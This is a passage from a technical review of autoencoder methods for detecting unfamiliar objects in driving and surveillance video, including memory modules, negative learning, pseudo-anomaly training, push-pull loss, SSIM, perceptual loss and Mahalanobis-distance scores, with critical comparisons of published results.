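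This design restricts the decoder much less than MemAE does, because the decoder receives the original code as well as the blended items. The code has 512 numbers at each of 32 by 32 positions, or 524,288 in total, for a frame of 65,536 pixels. With eight numbers per pixel there is no bottleneck, and nothing in the network's structure forces the decoder to use the memory.

Stephen and Menon (2021), in *Re Learning Memory Guided Normality for Anomaly Detection*, tried to reproduce the results and found a less consistent benefit. The table shows the AUROC for networks that reconstruct the current frame, first without a memory and then with one.

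| Videos | Park and colleagues | Stephen and Menon |
|---|---|---|
| UCSD-Ped2 | 0.864, 0.902 | 0.885, 0.873 |
| CUHK Avenue | 0.806, 0.828 | 0.811, 0.831 |
| ShanghaiTech | 0.658, 0.698 | 0.677, 0.641 |

They looked for the cause in a related version of the network, which predicts the next frame from the previous four. On ShanghaiTech, every code matched the same item out of ten, so the decoder received the same memory content for normal and abnormal frames. The network used six items on UCSD-Ped2 and nine on CUHK Avenue.

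Stephen and Menon then added a training term that forced the network to use all ten items equally. This raised the AUROC for reconstruction on ShanghaiTech to 0.711, which was higher than the score without a memory. They considered the term a stopgap and still doubted that the memory was helping on such complex videos.

The network that predicts frames could also bypass its memory through skip connections, which carry features from early encoder layers directly to the decoder. When Stephen and Menon replaced the deeper features with zeros, ones or random numbers, the output looked the same, because the first skip connection supplied nearly all the detail. Park and colleagues had removed these connections from the reconstruction version to prevent copying. A designer can test any memory network for this problem by scrambling what the memory returns. If the output stays the same, the memory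 isn't limiting what the decoder can produce.

Park and colleagues also keep updating the memory after training. Whenever a new frame has a low enough reconstruction error, its codes update the nearest memory items. This could help a road monitor adapt to rain or dusk. But if the network reconstructs an unfamiliar trailer well, the error stays low, the trailer's codes enter the memory, and the next such trailer may score even lower. The benefit is also uncertain. Park and colleagues found that updating raised the AUROC on UCSD-Ped2 from 0.871 to 0.902, whereas Stephen and Menon measured 0.877 without updates and 0.873 with them.

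Recent frames can also be a poor guide to what is normal. Lis and colleagues discuss a method that compares the road surface with similar images stored from earlier in the video. They point out that it would raise false alarms whenever the car reached a new road texture.

### Training on the blends as well

MemAE trains only on the combinations of stored items it uses to reconstruct normal images. The decoder isn't trained directly on other combinations, so it may turn them into anything, including an unfamiliar object. *Memory Augmented Generative Adversarial Networks for Anomaly Detection* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with a method called MEMGAN, which decodes random blends of the stored items during training. A discriminator that evaluates pairs of image and code pushes the decoder to turn every blend into a realistic normal image.

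The possible blends form the convex hull of the items, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. For three items in a plane, this is a triangle with the items at its corners. Yang and colleagues prove that, under ideal training with enough items, the codes of normal images fill exactly this region. They expect the codes of anomalies to lie outside it. The network would then have to move an anomaly's code into the region before decoding it, so the reconstructed image would differ from the original.

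The proof covers only normal images, so the encoder could still give an unfamiliar vehicle a code inside the region. The evidence that anomalies fall outside comes from plots of digit codes flattened to two dimensions, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the flattening distorts positions. If a vehicle's code did fall inside, a well-trained decoder should still produce a normal-looking image, so the error could be large, but this depends on how completely the adversarial training succeeded.

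On CIFAR-10, MEMGAN had an average AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.565 for MemAE in the same paper. When cars were the normal class, MemAE scored 0.362 and MEMGAN scored 0.525. When trucks were the normal class, they scored 0.381 and 0.656. Both MemAE scores are worse than chance, so MemAE usually reconstructed the novel images better than the familiar vehicles. This is probably because many of the novel images are simpler, such as an aeroplane against a plain sky. Replacing the code with stored patterns does not correct for how hard an image is to reconstruct.

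In a 2026 comparison by Yamaç and colleagues, both methods performed much worse than the best one, which explicitly trains the network not to reproduce damaged images.

| Method, tested on CIFAR-10 | Gong and colleagues, 2019 | Yang and colleagues, 2020 | Yamaç and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.571 | not listed | 0.690 |
| MemAE | 0.609 | 0.565 | 0.585 |
| MEMGAN | not listed | 0.648 | 0.653 |
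| Best method in the 2026 comparison | not listed | not listed | 0.717 |

In the last column, the plain autoencoder scores 0.690 and MemAE 0.585, but these figures probably come from different networks, so the gap is weak evidence that a memory makes an autoencoder worse. Eight of the ten class results for MemAE are identical to those Yang and colleagues published in 2020, so Yamaç and colleagues seem to have copied them instead of running MemAE again. Their plain autoencoder has a different design, and they chose when to stop training it using validation images that included anomalies.

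The two plain autoencoders differ by 0.119, about three times the gain Gong and colleagues got from adding a memory. A fair test would be to add the memory to the stronger network and change nothing else.

### Memories for driving video

Few published studies test these memories on unfamiliar road objects. The closest is the dashcam comparison by Haresh and colleagues, in which MemAE's gains on fixed cameras did not carry over to a camera on a moving truck, though most of the accidents involved ordinary vehicles. *What Matters in Autonomous Driving Anomaly Detection* (2024) describes anomaly detection from a vehicle's own viewpoint as largely unexplored compared with surveillance video.

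Several methods with "memory" in their names work on driving video, but they detect accidents. In *A Memory-Augmented Multi-Task Collaborative Framework for Unsupervised Traffic Accident Detection*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2023) store patterns of normal motion instead of appearance. They explain that surveillance methods transfer poorly to cars because the whole background moves and the lighting keeps changing. Their network reconstructs optical flow, the apparent movement of each pixel between frames, and predicts where surrounding vehicles will go. It raises its anomaly score when the flow is hard to reconstruct or the predicted positions are inconsistent.

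Such a network could detect a familiar car that suddenly swerves, but it is much less likely to flag an unfamiliar trailer moving along with the traffic, because the trailer's motion is normal. *Appearance Blur-driven AutoEncoder and Motion-guided Memory Module for Video Anomaly Detection* (2024) also stores normal motion, so it would have the same difficulty with an object that is unusual only in appearance. Liang and colleagues' method also depends on a ready-made object detector to supply the outlines whose movement the network predicts. If the detector doesn't recognise the trailer as an object, the network has no outline to follow.

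In *Memory-Augmented Online Video Anomaly Detection*, Rossi, Bernuzzi and colleagues (2023) use "memory" in yet another sense, for a running summary of earlier video from the same drive. This memory contains no list of normal patterns, so it doesn't limit what a decoder can reconstruct. Their system combines it with the last few frames and learns from accidents that people have labelled. The system reached an AUROC of 0.822 on a large collection of dashcam accidents, where plain reconstruction autoencoders had scored between 0.538 and 0.663.

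## Training the network not to reconstruct unfamiliar content

Narrow codes and memories restrict what an autoencoder can output, but training on normal images alone never penalises the network for copying anything else. Several methods add that penalty by including unfamiliar or deliberately altered images in training, so that the network learns not to copy them.

### Negative learning

Munawar and colleagues call their version negative learning. This is the modification that raised the AUROC on highway patches from about 0.875 to 0.96. It needs a large set of normal images x and a set of unwanted images y, which can be much smaller. Training then runs as follows:

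1. Make one pass through the normal images, changing the weights to lower Σ(x̂ − x)².
2. Make one or more passes through the unwanted images, changing the same weights to raise Σ(ŷ − y)².
3. Make another pass through the normal images, then go back to step 2 until the planned number of rounds is complete.

Normal and negative passes work against each other, so their balance matters. The slope of a squared error grows with the error, so normal passes tend to change the weights less as the copies of normal images improve, while negative passes tend to change them more as the copies of unwanted images get worse. Too many negative passes could therefore also ruin the copies of normal images, and too few would have little effect. In a test with handwritten digits, the team had about 50,000 normal images and 1,000 unwanted ones, so they made five negative passes after each normal pass.

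An ordinary autoencoder that had never trained on the unwanted digits, 3 and 5, still reconstructed both fairly accurately. After negative learning, the network turned them into the nearest familiar digits. It could still reconstruct an 8, which contains most of a 3, and a 6, which contains most of a 5. So a network can learn not to reconstruct an unfamiliar shape even when familiar shapes contain the same strokes.

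Munawar and colleagues add that the normal data must be less varied than the unwanted data. Their normal data are patches of asphalt, which all look similar, while the unwanted data are thumbnail photographs of almost anything. They say the method would not work if the roles were reversed, presumably because a network that can reconstruct the photographs can also reconstruct asphalt. Whole street scenes vary much more than asphalt, so it isn't clear that they meet this condition.

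A second highway experiment, with new video, used patches of road as normal data and patches from outside the road as unwanted data. With 50,000 road patches and 1,000 non-road patches, negative learning reached an AUROC of 0.964, compared with 0.833 and 0.753 for two standard classifiers trained to separate the two groups. The comparison did not include an ordinary autoencoder. A monitor trained this way treats every vehicle and bush as an anomaly, so it suits a search for obstacles on empty asphalt but can't distinguish an overturned trailer from normal traffic.

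### Altered images with a clean target

Negative learning can use real or synthetic examples of what the network should not copy. *Learning Not to Reconstruct Anomalies* (Astrid, Zaheer and colleagues, 2021) makes synthetic examples, called pseudo-anomalies, by altering normal images. The network receives an altered image x̃ in a fifth of the training steps and the normal image x in the rest. Training always minimises the squared difference between the output and x, so the network must remove the alteration. Unlike a loss term that only raises the error, this method gives the network a specific image to produce.

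They tried two alterations on surveillance video, using nearly the same network as Gong and colleagues' MemAE but without its memory. One pastes part of an unrelated thumbnail photograph into each frame and changes its position from frame to frame. The patch has soft edges so that the network can't just learn to look for a sharp outline. The other skips frames, which makes people seem to move two to five times as fast. The test videos contained real anomalies that the network had never trained on. In one video, someone tosses a backpack into the air, and the network trained on patches replaced the backpack with ordinary background.

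*Synthetic Temporal Anomaly Guided End-to-End Video Anomaly Detection* (2021) combines frame skipping with negative learning. It trains the autoencoder to increase its reconstruction error on clips with skipped frames, without giving it a clean target to reconstruct.

Both papers had to guess what anomalies would look like. Astrid, Zaheer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Autoencoder's Weakness to Generate Pseudo Anomalies*, avoid the guess by training a second network to produce the alterations. For each normal image, this generator outputs a pattern of noise to add. Its training minimises

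MSE(x̃, output for x̃) − λ · MSE(x̃, x)

The first term is small when the autoencoder copies the altered image, and the second lowers the loss more for larger alterations. Suppose λ is 0.1 and an alteration has a mean square of 0.04. If the autoencoder copies the altered image with an error of 0.001, the generator's loss is 0.001 − 0.004 = −0.003. If the autoencoder removes the alteration completely, the loss is 0.04 − 0.004 = 0.036. The generator therefore learns to make large changes that the autoencoder still copies. The autoencoder then learns to remove those changes, and the generator must learn to make different ones.

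The table compares AUROCs on the same three sets of surveillance video used to test MemAE.

| Training | UCSD-Ped2 | CUHK Avenue | ShanghaiTech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal clips only | 0.925 | 0.815 | 0.713 |
| Random noise (best of three strengths) | 0.933 | 0.821 | 0.719 |
| Learned noise | 0.946 | 0.832 | 0.732 |
| Pasted patches | 0.948 | 0.849 | 0.725 |
| Skipped frames, clean target | 0.965 | 0.847 | 0.760 |
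| Skipped frames, error raised | 0.984 | 0.871 | 0.737 |

Every alteration improved on ordinary training, and learned noise did better than random noise. Skipped frames did better than learned noise on all three datasets. Skipping frames reflects a deliberate guess that anomalies will move fast, which suited these datasets because many of their anomalies are people running or cycling past pedestrians. Neither way of using the skipped frames was consistently better than the other. Small differences in the table may be due to chance, because the 2024 paper reports the best of five runs.

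A network can miss real anomalies if the alterations used to train it are a poor guess at them. The network trained on pasted patches tended to miss a skateboarder whose board was almost invisible, so that only the movement was unusual. The network trained on skipped frames tended to miss a person with a pushchair, who looked unusual but walked at a normal pace. Both networks missed a very thin bicycle. *Video Anomaly Detection via Spatio-Temporal Pseudo-Anomaly Generation* (2023) trains two autoencoders, one on alterations of appearance and one on alterations of movement. Only the appearance autoencoder would be much use for detecting a trailer that moves along with the traffic.

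### The most disruptive small change

Salehi, Arya and colleagues (2020), in *ARAE*, choose alterations by their effect on the code. For each normal image x, they search for the small change that moves the code furthest, while no pixel may change by more than a limit ε. They set ε to 0.2 for handwritten digits and 0.05 for more detailed images. With g as the encoder and h as the decoder, training then minimises

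‖x − h(g(x̃))‖² + γ · ‖g(x̃) − g(x)‖²

The first term penalizes differences between the reconstruction and the clean image. The second, with γ = 0.1, penalizes changes in the code. The encoder could reduce the second term by giving all images nearly the same code, but the first term would then rise because the decoder could not distinguish the images.

The reasoning is that an autoencoder copies unfamiliar images using generic low-level features, which small changes easily disrupt. A code that withstands such changes should depend more on features specific to the normal images. In one demonstration, a network trained this way on 8s produced an 8 when given a 1. A denoising autoencoder, which learns to remove random noise, copied the 1 perfectly. Both networks had trained to recover clean images from altered ones, so the difference came from the type of alteration.

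On medical scans, the method reached an AUROC of 0.848 for brain haemorrhages and 0.970 for tumours, compared with 0.816 and 0.956 for the better of two rival methods. The rivals were different systems, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the adversarial training. *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* (2021) criticises Salehi and colleagues for altering only normal images when they tested resistance to deliberate attacks. Such a test can reveal false alarms, but not whether a small change to an unfamiliar object would hide it from the monitor.

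### Pull and push

Yamaç and colleagues combine a clean target with an explicit penalty for copying. Let x̂ be the output when the network receives the altered image x̃, let d be the distance between two images, and let δ = d(x̃, x) be the size of the alteration. The push-pull loss is

d(x̂, x) + max(0, αδ − d(x̂, x̃))

The first term pulls the output towards the clean image. The second, called a hinge, pushes the output away from the altered image and becomes zero once the distance between them reaches the margin αδ. The margin is larger for more heavily altered images. The full training objective also includes the ordinary reconstruction error on unaltered images, which keeps reconstructions of normal images accurate.

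If a pixel has a clean value of 0.5 and an altered value of 0.8, then δ = 0.3. The margin is 0.3 if α = 1 and 0.6 if α = 2.

| Output | Pull | Distance from altered value | Hinge, α = 1 | Hinge, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (a perfect copy) | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 (the clean value) | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

With α = 1, the hinge is active until the output reaches the clean value of 0.5, so it only reinforces the pull toward that value. With α = 2, the hinge stays active until the output reaches 0.2. The total loss is 0.3 at both 0.5 and 0.2, so the network may overshoot the clean value as far as 0.2 without extra penalty. Below 0.2, only the pull remains, and it draws the output back, whereas negative learning has no such limit on overshoot.

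In tests with one normal class at a time, the best results came with α at 2 or 3. Yamaç and colleagues explain that real images lie near the ideal set of normal images but not exactly on it, which leaves room for a margin larger than the alteration. Setting α to 0 removes the push and leaves a network that only learns to undo alterations, so it shows how much the push adds:

| Normal data | Ordinary training | Pull only | Pull and push |
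|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.947 | 0.985 | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.690 | 0.693 | 0.713 |

The pull alone accounts for about four fifths of the gain on the digits, while the push accounts for most of the gain on the CIFAR-10 photographs.

### A second autoencoder inside the first

Some unfamiliar images may still pass through the first autoencoder almost unchanged. Yamaç and colleagues therefore freeze its encoder and decoder and train a second autoencoder on the codes the encoder produces. They alter the codes of normal images and use the push-pull loss again to train the second network to recover the original codes. The first decoder then turns the corrected code into an image.

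When the normal digits were 4, 5 and 7, adding a second stage trained only to reproduce codes left the AUROC at 0.893, because that stage could pass every code along unchanged. Push-pull training raised the AUROC to 0.897 with one stage and 0.909 with two. The second stage often redrew an unfamiliar 1 as something like a 7.

How much the second stage helps depends on what the first lets through. When seven digits were normal and the digit 1 was novel, adding the second stage raised the AUROC from 0.722 to 0.816. When the digit 1 was among five normal digits, the AUROC barely changed, from 0.921 to 0.922. The second stage also can't recover anything the first has discarded. If the first encoder gives an overturned trailer the code of an ordinary van, the second stage has no information about the trailer, and the monitor has to rely on the difference between the original image and the reconstruction.

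### Rain, blur and murky water

Yamaç and colleagues also tested whether this training helps the network with kinds of change absent from its training. They used the autoencoder with the very large code, which had copied both sharp and blurred frames almost perfectly. The alterations used in training were blur, sensor noise, resizing and compression. The tests covered 16 settings, and the figures are average AUROCs.

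| Test images | Ordinary training | Push-pull | Push-pull, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise (1 setting) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Blur (7) | 0.568 | 0.889 | 0.903 |
| Rain (5) | 0.440 | 0.946 | 0.958 |
| Underwater (3) | 0.295 | 0.967 | 0.985 |
| All 16 | 0.504 | 0.929 | 0.941 |

The training turned the network from a useless monitor into a good one without shrinking its latent code. The training alterations did not include rain or underwater scenes, so the monitor's performance on them suggests that the benefit extends beyond the alterations used.

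The rain result is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because the normal test images also differed from the rainy ones in content and fine detail. For both rain and underwater scenes, the normal images were crops from a separate collection of very high-resolution photographs, whereas most of those for blur were sharp versions of the same frames. This difference can raise the score. On one set of blurred video frames, the AUROC with push-pull was 0.947 against sharp versions of the same frames and 0.998 against the separate collection.

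The reconstruction quality supports the same conclusion. After push-pull training, the network reconstructed the separate collection at about 44 dB but the sharp video frames at only 34 dB, with roughly 11 times the squared error. The five sets of rain images averaged between 32 and 39 dB, so a clear video frame could look as unfamiliar as a rainy photograph. Measuring how much of the score is due to rain would require comparing the same scenes with and without it.

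Push-pull training also made some results worse. For the mildest blur, the AUROC fell from 0.727 to 0.608, and to 0.600 with the second stage. On clean frames from the main blur test, reconstruction quality fell from 63 to 43 dB. This is about 90 times the squared error, although an error at 43 dB is still hard to see.

All of these test images are ordinary scenes degraded across much of the picture, as happens at nightfall. The results support using such a monitor to detect bad viewing conditions, but they don't show that it would detect an unfamiliar vehicle.

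### What can stand in for an unknown object

The mathematical guarantee behind these methods covers only the alterations used in training. Suppose an altered image is 5 units from its clean original, and the network returns something within 1 unit of the original. The output must then be at least 4 units from the altered image, so its reconstruction error is large. This bound does not extend to images that were not used in training, so Yamaç and colleagues describe their guarantee as local to the sampled alterations.

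The wrong alterations can leave a blind spot untouched. In the earlier example, vans lie at (a, 0, 0), buses lie at (0, b, 0), and an unfamiliar vehicle at (3, 3, 0) is in their span but not their union. Suppose engineers alter the van (3, 0, 0) by adding noise in the third direction, to get (3, 0, 3). A network that sets the third number to zero recovers the clean van with no training error, but it also copies (3, 3, 0) perfectly. To remove this blind spot, the alterations have to mix vans with buses. If (3, 3, 0) appears in training equally often as an altered van and as an altered bus, the output with the lowest squared error is the average of the two targets, (1.5, 1.5, 0). This output differs from the input by a mean squared error of 1.5, which a monitor can detect, although it is neither a van nor a bus.

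The useful alterations for a road monitor are probably new arrangements of familiar parts, such as a wheel on a roof or the front of a van joined to the back of a bus. Noise and blur don't create these. Neither do adversarial changes of at most 0.05 per pixel, so a network trained on such changes would have to generalise far beyond them to reject an overturned trailer.

Some evidence suggests that a network trained not to reconstruct certain images will also fail to reconstruct other unfamiliar ones. Munawar and colleagues trained a digit network using only 3s and 5s as unwanted images, then tested it on random shapes. Their network did not reproduce the shapes, while an ordinary autoencoder did. They conclude that one need not know what every anomaly looks like. However, they show this with example pictures and give no detection rate, and random shapes differ far more from digits than a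 strange trailer does from a truck.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained anomaly detectors for images and text with a large auxiliary collection of outliers. They found that this significantly improved the detection of anomalies that were not in the collection, though the benefit depended on the collection's characteristics. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) warns that the outliers used in training probably don't capture everything that makes an image anomalous, and that the approach falls short when normal data are highly diverse or anomalies are very subtle. Both conditions may apply to a busy street with an unfamiliar vehicle that resembles familiar ones.

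The surveillance results are the closest evidence for reconstruction, since the test anomalies were real and the pasted patches were not copies of them. The gain was larger where the scene was simple. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, pasted patches raised the share of novel frames detected at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate from about 65 to 74 per cent on UCSD-Ped2, but only from about 20 to 21 per cent on ShanghaiTech, which has 13 different scenes, far fewer than a moving car encounters.

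On UCSD-Ped2, Astrid and colleagues tried patches from several image collections and several ways of blending them in, and every combination beat ordinary training. Even patches cut from the normal training videos helped, which the researchers think is because cropping a person or object leaves an abnormal shape. The same method could provide training examples for a road monitor, using misplaced wheels and pieces of bodywork, without anyone having to predict which strange objects will appear.

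Pasting in whole objects is riskier. A complete car pasted into an empty lane looks like ordinary traffic, so a network trained to reconstruct the lane without it will learn to erase cars. The monitor would then raise an alarm at normal vehicles. Engineers would have to exclude pasted objects that could belong where they are placed, but those examples most closely resemble an unfamiliar vehicle driving in its lane.

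## Comparing features or perception outputs instead of pixels

If an autoencoder reconstructs an unfamiliar trailer as an ordinary van, the monitor may still fail to detect the difference because squared pixel error can give it little weight. The two vehicles can be equally bright over most of their surface, while foliage that the network blurs produces large errors. Several methods therefore compare the original image with its reconstruction by structure, by the features that another network extracts from them, or by the labels that the car's perception software gives them.

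None of these comparisons can help if the copy is perfect. Let F be any fixed calculation on an image, such as the activations of a large network or the label from a classifier. If the output x̂ equals the input x, then F(x̂) equals F(x), and the distance between them is zero. Near-perfect copies are hard to detect too. If F changes by at most L units for each unit of change in the image, then

‖F(x̂) − F(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖x̂ − x‖

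A better feature extractor or perception model F can only magnify a difference that already exists between an image and its reconstruction. It also magnifies errors on familiar objects, so it helps only if it magnifies those less than errors on unfamiliar ones. GANomaly, which Habib and colleagues tested on street images, already compared codes instead of pixels, but it still had almost no difference to measure when it reproduced a motorcycle without distortion.

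Engineers can replace the pixel comparison in training, in scoring, or in both. The training loss determines which mistakes the network learns to avoid, and the score determines which mistakes raise an alarm. *Autoencoders Without Reconstruction for Textural Anomaly Detection* trains a network to repair damaged pictures of materials such as leather and wood. Its training loss is based on features, but its final score is the size of the network's correction at each pixel. A more radical change is to give the autoencoder features to reconstruct instead of images.

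### Structural similarity

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches of two images, often 11 by 11 pixels. For a patch x and its copy y,

SSIM(x, y) = [(2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)]

Here μ is a patch's average brightness and σ² its variance. The covariance σₓᵧ is high when both patches get lighter and darker in the same places. The constants c₁ and c₂, usually 0.0001 and 0.0009 for brightness between 0 and 1, prevent division by zero. Identical patches score 1, unrelated patches score about 0, and a patch and its negative can score close to −1.

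Suppose a patch has stripes of brightness 0.4 and 0.6, and two networks copy it differently:

| Copy | Mean squared error | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| The same stripes, 0.1 brighter | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Flat grey at 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Squared error is the same for both copies, while SSIM heavily penalises the one that lost the stripes. But a network that blurs familiar gravel gets the same low SSIM score as one that blurs an unfamiliar object.

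Chen and colleagues used SSIM both to train an autoencoder and to score its output. They first ran each image through a network that predicts the steering angle and extracted a saliency map showing which pixels contributed most to the prediction. Their autoencoder, which compressed its input to 16 numbers, reconstructed these maps instead of the camera images. The maps leave out details that shouldn't affect steering, such as the shape of clouds or the colour of shop signs.

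The familiar images came from a Udacity dataset of real driving in Mountain View, California, and the novel ones from a model car on an indoor track. With squared error on the original images, the network blurred both kinds, and the copies were hard to tell apart. Squared error on saliency maps worked better, and SSIM on saliency maps worked best. The average SSIM was about 0.7 for 500 familiar test images and close to 0 for 500 indoor ones, and the monitor flagged all the indoor images. Chen and colleagues didn't report SSIM on the original images, so their results don't show how much SSIM would help without the maps.

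An indoor track differs from a Californian road in almost every respect, so this test involved a new environment rather than a new object on a familiar road. A second test added noise to familiar road images. SSIM, unlike squared error, separated the saliency maps of the noisy images from those of the clean ones, but the gap was smaller than for the indoor track because features such as lane markings were still visible. An unfamiliar vehicle would leave even more of the scene unchanged. The saliency map could also omit the vehicle if the steering network doesn't respond to it.

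A later monitor called ThirdEye also works on maps of the driving network's attention, and can score them with an autoencoder. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) explains that ThirdEye uses these maps because an autoencoder that works on camera images is connected to the driving network only through their shared training data, so its alarms may have little relation to the inputs that network handles poorly.

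Better evidence for SSIM comes from work on actual road obstacles. In *Road Anomaly Detection by Partial Image Reconstruction with Segmentation Coupling*, Vojir, Sipka and colleagues (2021) trained a network to reconstruct road surface well and everything else badly. They combined its reconstruction error, measured with SSIM, with the output of a segmentation network, which labels every pixel as a class such as road, car or building. They then replaced SSIM with a squared-error measure and left the rest of the system unchanged.

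| Version | Average precision | Normal pixels flagged when catching 95% of obstacle pixels |
|---|---|---|
| SSIM | 82.9% | 5.1% |
| Squared-error measure | 69.5% | 10.2% |
| SSIM, without synthetic obstacles in training | 60.9% | 11.5% |

These are averages over four sets of road images, one of which is a subset of another, and the test covered only the road area. SSIM halved the false alarms, but pasting synthetic obstacles into the training images had an even larger effect. Training explicitly discouraged the system from copying, which left differences for SSIM to magnify. The system still raised false alarms on long cracks and lane markings.

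Adey and colleagues list earlier results on factory textures for ordinary autoencoders trained with squared error or SSIM. The average AUROC was 0.70 with squared error and 0.78 with SSIM. The score for carpet rose from 0.59 to 0.87, while wood stayed at 0.73.

### Perceptual loss

SSIM still works on brightness values. A perceptual loss instead compares the activations of a network that has already learned to recognise objects. Road studies often use VGG, a convolutional network trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet. *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes* defines the difference as

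V(x, x̂) = Σᵢ (1/Mᵢ) · ‖F⁽ⁱ⁾(x) − F⁽ⁱ⁾(x̂)‖₁

where F⁽ⁱ⁾ is the output of layer i, Mᵢ is the number of values in that layer, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. Early layers respond to edges and textures, later ones to larger shapes.

Suppose a row of ten pixels is black except for one white pixel, which is part of a thin pole. A copy without the pole has one wrong pixel and a mean squared error of 0.1. A copy that draws the pole one pixel too far to the right has two wrong pixels and an error of 0.2, so squared error favours leaving the pole out. *Improving Image Autoencoder Embeddings with Perceptual Loss* (2020) similarly criticises pixel-wise loss for barely rising when a copy omits a small detail that people consider important. The features of a recognition network should change more when the pole disappears than when it moves slightly.

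Perceptual loss also has weaknesses. *Perceptual Image Anomaly Detection* (2019) shows that it varies with image contrast, and proposes a version that varies less. Later layers also have low resolution, so they may barely register a small object. And if VGG produces similar features for a strange trailer and the van the autoencoder reconstructs in its place, the loss will be low even though the pixels differ.

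Two studies each tested both pixel and feature comparisons on the same reconstructions. *UMAD* (Bogdoll, Ollick and colleagues, 2024) used simulated streets with unexpected objects or animals on the road, and reconstructed them with a world model, a network trained to reconstruct and predict what a car's sensors record. *Anomalies-by-Synthesis* (Jiang, Ancha and colleagues, 2025) used real off-road images and a generative model that replaces people, vehicles and buildings with natural scenery. The second study took its features from CLIP, a network trained on images and captions.

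| Test | Measure | Pixels | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated streets | Average precision | 0.070 | 0.109 |
| Simulated streets | Normal pixels flagged when catching 95% of novel ones | 78% | 33% |
| RUGD, off-road | Area under precision-recall curve | 0.302 | 0.709 |
| RELLIS, off-road | Area under precision-recall curve | 0.144 | 0.568 |

The feature results for the simulated streets are calculated from the percentage improvements that Bogdoll and colleagues report over a baseline, Park and colleagues' memory network retrained on simulated driving. The baseline had an average precision of 0.064 and flagged 90 per cent of normal pixels, so its memory was little help on streets. Comparing features still flagged a third of normal pixels, far too many for a usable monitor. When Bogdoll and colleagues averaged the feature score over automatically generated object outlines, the average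 precision rose to about 0.19, but no combination of scores with these outlines flagged fewer than about 56 per cent of normal pixels.

Jiang and colleagues say pixels did badly in their test because the generative model changes the whole picture slightly, which adds errors everywhere, and because a brown vehicle has nearly the same colours as the mud that replaces it. But their results also suggest that good features can perform well without any reconstruction. They stored 50,000 CLIP feature vectors from training images and scored each new pixel by its distance from the nearest stored vector. This reached 0.705 on RUGD and 0.536 on RELLIS, almost as good as the full method. The advantage of features over pixels also depends on the measure. On an F1 score that gives large and small objects more equal weight, features scored 0.599 and pixels 0.591 on RUGD.

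Ohgushi, Horiguchi and Yamanaka (2020), in *Road Obstacle Detection Method Based on an Autoencoder with Semantic Segmentation*, found a smaller benefit on real streets with lost cargo and similar obstacles. Their score multiplies a perceptual loss over five VGG layers by the segmentation network's uncertainty about each pixel. The AUROC was 0.96 with both parts, 0.94 without the perceptual loss and 0.92 without the uncertainty. They report that the perceptual loss tends to miss more obstacles because its later layers blur the map. Computing the score took about a second per image on a powerful graphics card, while the reconstruction took 0.07 seconds.

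Some designers also train with the perceptual loss. *Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging with Deep Perceptual Autoencoders* (2020) uses it as the only loss, in both training and scoring, so the copies don't have to look realistic. It argues that a network learns the common patterns of normal images more easily if it doesn't have to match every pixel. But like ordinary training, training this way doesn't penalise the network for copying an unfamiliar object.

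The autoencoder's own encoder can also supply the features. *OAAE* (2021) describes RaPP, a method that runs the reconstruction through the encoder again and compares its activations with the original image's at every hidden layer. This changes only the score, so engineers can add it to an already trained network. On street images, however, a score from Habib and colleagues that compared one encoder's codes for the original and the reconstruction did no better than chance.

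### Measuring how unusual the code is

A perfectly copied object has no reconstruction error, but its code may still be unusual. Denouden and colleagues therefore added a score that doesn't use the output at all. The Mahalanobis distance of a code z is

D(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

where μ is the average training code and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number in the code varies and which numbers vary together. For a code of one number, D is the number of standard deviations from the average.

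In the earlier two-pixel example, suppose that normal codes have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

| Input | Code | Reconstruction error | Distance of the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 1.1), a normal point | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| (2, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (100, 100) | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The error detects (2, 0) and the distance detects (100, 100). With more numbers in the code, the distance also accounts for how they vary together. Suppose two of the numbers represent a vehicle's width and height, each with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. A vehicle 2 units wider and 2 units taller than average has a distance of 2.1. One that is 2 units wider but 2 units lower than average has a distance of 8.9, because normal vehicles are rarely both wide and low.

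Denouden and colleagues divided the distance and the error each by its standard deviation on normal validation images, then added the results. At the code size that worked best for the error alone, the combined score raised the AUROC for eight of the ten training digits. The table includes some of these results and two for wider codes.

| Training digit | Numbers in the code | Error only | Error and distance |
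|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0.861 | 0.912 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.778 | 0.836 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.920 | 0.802 |
| 0 | 128 | 0.854 | 0.972 |
| 0 | 512 | 0.848 | 0.773 |

The distance offset much of the harm from a code that was too wide, but not when the code had 512 numbers. A covariance matrix for 512 numbers has 131,328 separate entries, and there were only about 5,000 training images of a 0 to estimate them from, which may be why the distance became unreliable.

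Bouman and Heskes's objection, that an anomaly's code can lie close to normal codes, is especially serious when there are several familiar kinds of object. Suppose vans have an average code of (6, 0), buses have an average of (0, 6), and both are equally common. The overall average is then (3, 3). The unfamiliar vehicle from the earlier example, at (3, 3, 0), has this same code, so its distance from the average is zero. A linear network also copies it perfectly, so its combined score is zero, lower than for any real van or bus. Denouden and colleagues could not have found this problem in their tests, because each network had only one familiar digit. They left multiple classes to future work.

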